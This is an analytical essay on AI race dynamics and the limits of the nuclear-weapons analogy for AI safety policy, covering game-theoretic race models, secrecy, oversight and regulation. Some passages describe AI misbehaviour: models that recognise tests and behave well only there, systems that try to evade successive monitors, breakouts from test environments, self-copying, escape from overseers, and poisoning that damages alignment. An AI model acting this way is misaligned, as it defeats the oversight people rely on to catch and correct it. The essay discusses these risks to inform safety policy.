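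*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how competition can lead AI developers to take fewer precautions. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

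A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between them. A team does not care who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose two teams have *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both start with complete safety, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level *s* by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 1 more than losing, so this adds about 0.01 to the team's expected payoff. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by 0.01 if the team wins, which happens about half the time, so it subtracts about 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, the team lowers its safety level, and so does the other team.

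As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI may cause a disaster. At *s* = 0.5, another cut would gain a team only 0.005 and lose it the same amount, so both teams stop. Each still has a 50 percent chance of winning, but the chance of disaster is now 50 percent, so each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. Both would have done better if both had kept all their precautions, but neither could safely do so alone.

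With *n* teams, the safety level at which they stop is

s = μ / (e × n)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability or everyone's. The table applies their formulas with *μ* = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Disaster risk if nobody's capability is known | If each team knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
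|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Having fewer teams lowers the risk, which supports merging several companies into one national project. But the benefit could disappear if the merger made a foreign rival more hostile. If every team's capabilities are public, the risk is 67 percent both with five teams and an enmity of 0.5 and with two teams and an enmity of 1.

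In the model, the race is more dangerous when teams know something about capabilities than when they know nothing. A team that knows it is weak may gamble, and a leader who sees a rival close behind may drop precautions to stay ahead. But hiding capabilities from rivals can raise or lower the risk. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, it raises the risk from 42 to 56 percent. With an enmity of 1, and with *μ* = 2 so that skill matters more than risk-taking, it lowers the risk from 42 to 33 percent. The model leaves out the effect of secrecy on trust. It also leaves out the sharing of information about safety flaws, which could help every team.

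The percentages are not forecasts. In the model, there is one winner, only the winner can cause a disaster, and every precaution slows a team down. Teams also understand the risk, and no regulator or agreement can stop them from cutting precautions. Real companies have reasons to be careful that the model omits, since customers may prefer a safe product and some safety research also makes AI systems more useful. But they may also underestimate the danger, which would make them more reckless than the teams in the model.

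### When safer technology raises the risk

More spending on safety can make an accident more likely if it encourages earlier deployment. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, two states learn about a technology over time and repeatedly choose whether to wait, use a weaker version that they understand well, or use the most powerful version they can build. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*. A state that waits may learn to use the technology safely, but its rival may win in the meantime.

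In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts slightly ahead. Suppose each use of the most powerful version has a 21 percent chance of causing a disaster, and engineers reduce that chance to 16 percent. At 21 percent, both states can agree in practice to hold back, and if the state that is behind catches up, they use only the weaker version. At 16 percent, each state uses the most powerful version it can at every stage. The technology is about a quarter safer, but the total risk of disaster rises because the states no longer hold back.

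This effect reverses once the technology is safe enough, and further improvements then lower the total risk. Improvements start to help sooner between fierce rivals, who would have used the dangerous version anyway. The finding is therefore a poor argument against safety research and a better one for agreeing on when to deploy a system, so that developers do not use every safety improvement as a reason to go faster.

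The model also complicates the claim that a lead gives a state more time for safety. A state far behind may give up, and moderately hostile states may be cautious until they are level. But a capable state slightly behind a bitter rival has a strong reason to cut corners, and the risk can fall if it catches up. Slowing a rival could therefore be dangerous if it leaves the rival close enough to cut corners. Hendrycks and Khoja cite two of MAIM's critics who thought in 2025 that the United States and China were probably only months apart.

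Stafford and colleagues assume that each state knows how much its rival has learned, always considers a disaster worse than losing, and cannot cause a disaster once it has mastered the technology. They also look at the safest of the possible outcomes, so real states that fail to coordinate could do worse.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and that they responded to what their opponents had just done. Their willingness to take risks did not explain the results on its own. Players in a game have much less at stake than a company or a government, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a race than of how often real developers cut corners.

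### Is oversight falling behind?

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee. Fujimoto and Benz think that methods for examining the inner workings of AI models are not yet good enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even so, developers are giving models more to do, and Anthropic's reports of break-ins show that test environments do not always contain the models.

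Competition may not be the only cause of these gaps in oversight. Understanding a large AI model would be difficult even for one company with no rivals. As with NORAD's computers, late controls do not by themselves show that a race caused the delay. Better evidence would be a case in which a company released a model early, or moved people away from safety work, because it feared a competitor. Much of that evidence would be in internal emails and test records that outsiders cannot see.

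## Where does the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI fail?

AI differs from nuclear weapons in what it is, who builds it and how it can fail. Some of these differences weaken the lessons of the Cold War, and others strengthen them. Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that analysts have likened AI to more than fifty other things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but that nuclear weapons appear to have become the dominant comparison.

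### A bomb has no aims

A safety switch behaves the same way whether or not an engineer is watching. When Sandia engineers burned and crushed switches, the results were therefore evidence of how the switches would behave in a real crash. A misaligned AI system might behave well in a test because it recognises the test, then pursue its own aims later.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of 100 real tasks. If it misbehaves just as often in tests, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tests is about 1 in 23,000. If it recognises 95 percent of the tests and behaves well in those, the chance rises to 61 percent. A spotless record is therefore even less reassuring for AI than for nuclear weapons, which strengthens the case for the Drell panel's rule that designers must prove a weapon safe. The same problem makes it much harder to prove that an AI model is safe.

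Adding safeguards may also reduce risk less for AI than for nuclear weapons. Sandia's engineers multiplied together the small failure probabilities of a weapon's two strong links. A fire that closed one of these switches would not try to close the other, but a misaligned AI system that had evaded one monitor would have a reason to try to evade the second. The two failures would then not be independent, so their probabilities could not simply be multiplied.

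Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that nuclear security is a matter of controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. AI safety also means controlling a system that might "outfox its creators". The closest nuclear precedent for a misaligned system may therefore be a disloyal insider rather than an accident such as a fire. Rules like the ban on leaving anyone alone with a weapon could help with AI, but an AI system might outthink everyone guarding it, which a human saboteur was unlikely to do.

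Rehman also worries that an enemy who feeds false data to an AI system could damage the features that keep it aligned. Jamming can blind a radar but cannot give it new aims. An attack meant to weaken a rival's AI could cause the accident both sides fear, which strengthens the lesson that a security measure can backfire.

Nuclear engineers could not list every possible failure either. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had to calculate whether the first bomb might ignite the atmosphere, because no small experiment could settle the question. Many AI accidents will have nothing to do with a system's aims. Software that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher fails much like the 46-cent chip at NORAD did, and the same lessons about independent checks and time to decide apply.

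### Flaws that nobody has found

Secrecy about the W69 hid a danger that many insiders understood, whereas an AI system may have a flaw that even its developers don't know about. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, warns that the opacity of modern AI systems produces "unknown unknowns".

Earlier publicity might have taken the W69 off the bombers sooner. Sandia had already identified the problem, and in 1990 outsiders only had to force a decision about it. An AI company cannot publish a flaw it has not found, so openness alone would achieve less with AI. Access for outside researchers would matter more, because they may have to discover the flaw themselves, and for that they need to test the model, not just read a report about it.

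Secrecy can do harm even when it hides no flaw. Hatz describes a study by Zaidi and Dafoe of early attempts to put the atomic bomb under international control. They concluded that secrecy can severely damage deliberation inside organisations and the trust that cooperation requires. Neither effect depends on how the technology works, so this part of the lesson applies to AI.

People sometimes wanted secrecy for safety, too. Before the atomic bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret because he feared a catastrophe. Katja Grace studied his efforts and, according to Hatz, found that their success was limited or ambiguous at best.

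### Failures that spread

A nuclear accident is usually local unless it starts a war. The plutonium at Palomares, for example, contaminated the land around one village. An AI system, however, could copy itself to other computers, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that such systems could come to outnumber people.

Copies of a model also share its flaws. Suppose a country has 10,000 bombs, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, there will be about one failure a year on average, and engineers will soon learn that something is wrong. Now suppose that 10,000 copies of an AI model each have the same chance of failing, but always fail together. The average is still one failure a year, but almost every year will pass without any failures, and in the rare year when one copy fails, all 10,000 will. This is the common-mode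 failure that defeated duplicated safeguards in the Cold War, on a much larger scale. A long record without accidents would therefore be weak evidence that the model is safe.

However, copying can help with repairs. The refit that Sandia proposed in 1974 would have taken about ten years, whereas a company that runs a model only on its own servers can replace every copy much faster. It loses that ability if it releases the weights, which, like a launched missile, cannot be recalled. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, write that very little can be done to stop an openly released model from spreading.

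Not every AI accident would be sudden or final. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's security research centre CISAC, compares the danger of AI to nuclear winter, the climate disruption that would follow a nuclear war, rather than to the war itself. It warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the "all-or-nothing thinking" that made the arms race so dangerous. If the harm builds up through many small failures, people will have more chances to correct it than a president would after a mistaken launch.

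### Companies and daily use

Governments built nuclear weapons mainly to deter their enemies and have used only two in war. Companies build most AI and sell it to as many people as they can. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023, companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two.

Daily use gives AI developers far more evidence about failures than nuclear officials had. To learn how often a false alarm leads to a launch, those officials would have needed about 30,000 false alarms. That would have taken thousands of years, so they had to guess. An AI model that performs a million tasks a day would provide that many trials in 43 minutes, so its developers can measure how often it makes ordinary errors. They learn much less about a failure that happens only when a system has a rare chance to escape its overseers.

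Commercial use also adds to the pressure to move quickly. A nuclear weapon could deter an attack while it sat in storage, but an AI company earns little from a model it holds back. The fear of losing customers can therefore reinforce the fear of losing to China, and the commercial fear would remain even if the United States and China made peace.

Gibbons sees one useful similarity, which is that an American president alone can order a nuclear launch and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But she and two other experts agree that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to publicly releasing a model that people can adapt and improve. Another difference is that the head of a company has weeks to consider a release, so having too few people who can object is a greater danger than rushed judgment.

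The Drell panel's remedies relied on a cabinet secretary's authority to order the armed services to remove a weapon. Governments have less direct authority over AI companies. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons.

### Months instead of minutes

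Launch on warning gave a president a few minutes to act. AI companies take months to build a new model, so a government worried about a rival usually has time to gather intelligence, consult experts and talk to the other side. Launch on warning is therefore a poor guide to most AI policy, though it is more relevant to automated weapons and perhaps to the last stage of a race in which governments threaten to sabotage each other's projects.

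Extra time helps only if officials have something reliable to check. Officers could quickly dismiss the false attack warning of November 1979 because the sensors had detected nothing. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior American officials still doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that there will be no equivalent of those filters for detecting the first superintelligence. A government could investigate a false alarm about AI for months and still not know whether it was real, so the lesson about acting on uncertain warnings still applies over the longer timescale.

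Analysts also disagree about how much a lead of a few months matters. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Rehman adds that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through the economy, and that a country's ability to adopt such technologies often mattered more than inventing them. If AI follows this pattern, a government can finish its safety tests while a rival moves ahead without losing much. AI Frontiers allows that superintelligence, which most supporters of a race have in mind, might be an exception.

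### Could a country answer a rival's lead?

Missile submarines let a president wait out an uncertain warning of attack, because the United States could still retaliate if the warning proved true. A country facing a rival with superintelligence might not have that option. This difference supports security-first policies more than any other difference does, because it suggests that a country that falls behind may never recover.

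Introducing an interview with two Carnegie Endowment analysts, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez listed three ways some theorists think AI could disarm a nuclear power. It could find all of the country's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry its orders, or improve missile defences enough to stop retaliation. An attacker would need near-perfect success. If it had a 95 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines, and the searches were independent, there would still be a 40 percent chance that at least one escaped, and one submarine can destroy many cities. A single breakthrough that exposed all ten together would be much more dangerous.

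The side hiding its weapons could use AI too. Rehman imagines underwater drones that imitate submarines and false images planted in an enemy's satellite data. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome such countermeasures. But the paper also warns that countries might be quick to fire in a crisis even if they only feared that AI could disarm them. The Cold War lesson holds here, because the missile gap showed how strongly a government can react to a threat that does not exist.

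Even if a country could gain a lead in AI that its rivals could not counter, that would not settle whether it should race. A superintelligence powerful enough to defeat every rival might also be powerful enough to defeat the country that built it. If AI could become that powerful, both coming second and having an accident would be worse.

### Can a loose comparison still give a warning?

In her review of 43 works, Hatz examined the common objections to the comparison. Critics point out that AI is useful for almost everything, that software is harder to detect and monitor than nuclear material, and that private companies lead its development. AI also changes quickly and unpredictably, and governments do not agree about its dangers as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima.

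Most of these objections concern attempts to copy nuclear institutions, especially the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. AI Frontiers argues that this system works because plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce and governments can restrict them. Computer chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced chips into China. Klyman and Piliero add that inspectors can tell a peaceful reactor from a bomb programme, whereas the same AI model might help one person design a medicine and another make a nerve agent. These are good reasons to doubt that an IAEA for AI would work, but they have little bearing on whether secrecy delays repairs or rivalry encourages haste.

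Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives researchers theories and terms for describing rivalry, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and provides warnings from policies that failed. Researchers can also learn from the differences, which may show that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

She is right about warnings when they depend on something the two cases share. The W69 stayed on alert because officials who knew about a danger did not want to act, and the public could not press them. The same thing could happen with any technology. The Cold War can suggest what to look for in an AI policy, but its risk estimates do not apply to AI. The chance that a switch fails in a fire, for example, is no guide to the chance of an AI accident.

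Comparing AI to the atomic bomb may also lead a government to conclude that it needs a new Manhattan Project, even if the person making the comparison meant to urge caution. Hatz responds that researchers should examine the analogy critically because policymakers already use it.

She also reports limits that apply to any study of this history. There was only one Cold War, the historical record may be biased, and nobody can rerun the period with different policies. The most useful part of nuclear history may also change before researchers finish studying it. Early works in her review compared AI to nuclear science in the 1940s, when scientists were only starting to see what fission might do. Many later works looked to nuclear treaties and regulators.

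### Planes, medicines and germs

Some critics would rather learn from other technologies. AI Frontiers recommends the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization as models, because they set standards for products that people worldwide already use. Klyman and Piliero suggest that companies assess a powerful model's risks in a secure facility before releasing it, much as biologists should before experimenting with dangerous pathogens.

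| Technology | What it shares with AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Companies build it, people use it daily, and investigators learn from many small failures | A crash does not copy itself to other aircraft |
| Medicines | Developers test a product before selling it to millions of people | A drug cannot behave differently because it recognises a trial |
| Nuclear power | Nobody wants an accident, but operators may not understand a flaw in the design | Plants are few, fixed in place and slow to build |
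| Biotechnology | A pathogen can escape from a laboratory and multiply | A pathogen does not plan |
| Nuclear weapons | Rivals fear falling behind and may accept more danger to avoid it | Weapons have no aims and do not copy themselves |

Hatz found that researchers who study civilian industries are fairly optimistic about regulating AI within a country. These researchers recommend that developers show in advance that certain risks are below a fixed limit, and that companies agree beforehand which incidents they must report. Both ideas suit a technology with many users and many small failures better than anything in the nuclear weapons programme does.

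But aviation regulators rarely hear that grounding an unsafe aircraft would let an enemy win a war. Nuclear officials heard that kind of argument constantly, so their history is a better guide to what happens when safety competes with fear of a rival. Klyman and Piliero also recommend a non-nuclear Cold War precedent, the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It let the American and Soviet navies keep their ships but limited how the ships behaved near each other and required notice of dangerous manoeuvres. They suggest governments could similarly announce dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs.

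Makrehchi compares AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and the spread of computers, and concludes that societies eventually learned to govern all their past upheavals. This is only mildly reassuring because none of those upheavals involved a technology that might resist being governed.

### Choosing the cases

A historian could use other Cold War cases to argue that security measures kept the peace. Hidden submarines and hardened silos made a first strike less attractive. Spy satellites ended American fears of a missile gap. In 1979 and 1980, American officers used evidence from early-warning satellites and radars to dismiss false warnings of an attack. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) credits both sides' ability to survive a first strike with limiting conflict between great powers since the late 1950s.

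This is a serious objection, because accidents are easier to document than attacks that deterrence prevented. A bomber crash, for example, leaves wreckage and an investigators' report. Fujimoto and Benz, who consider nuclear policy a "satisfactory template" for AI arms control, quote two historians' remark that deterrence "succeeds when nothing happens". Suppose that 16 of 20 security measures prevented attacks without causing any accidents, and that the other four caused accidents. Someone who began with the accident reports would find only those four, and might conclude that security measures are usually dangerous.

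Classification biases the record in the other direction, because governments still hide some of their close calls. Nobody knows which bias is larger. The accidents and false warnings therefore show how security measures can create danger, but not how often they do.

Following a single measure over time, instead of collecting accidents, can reduce the problem. Airborne alert is the best example because the accident record continues after the flights ended. Even in this case, supporters of security measures can fairly reply that the missiles in silos and submarines that made the flights less necessary were security measures too.
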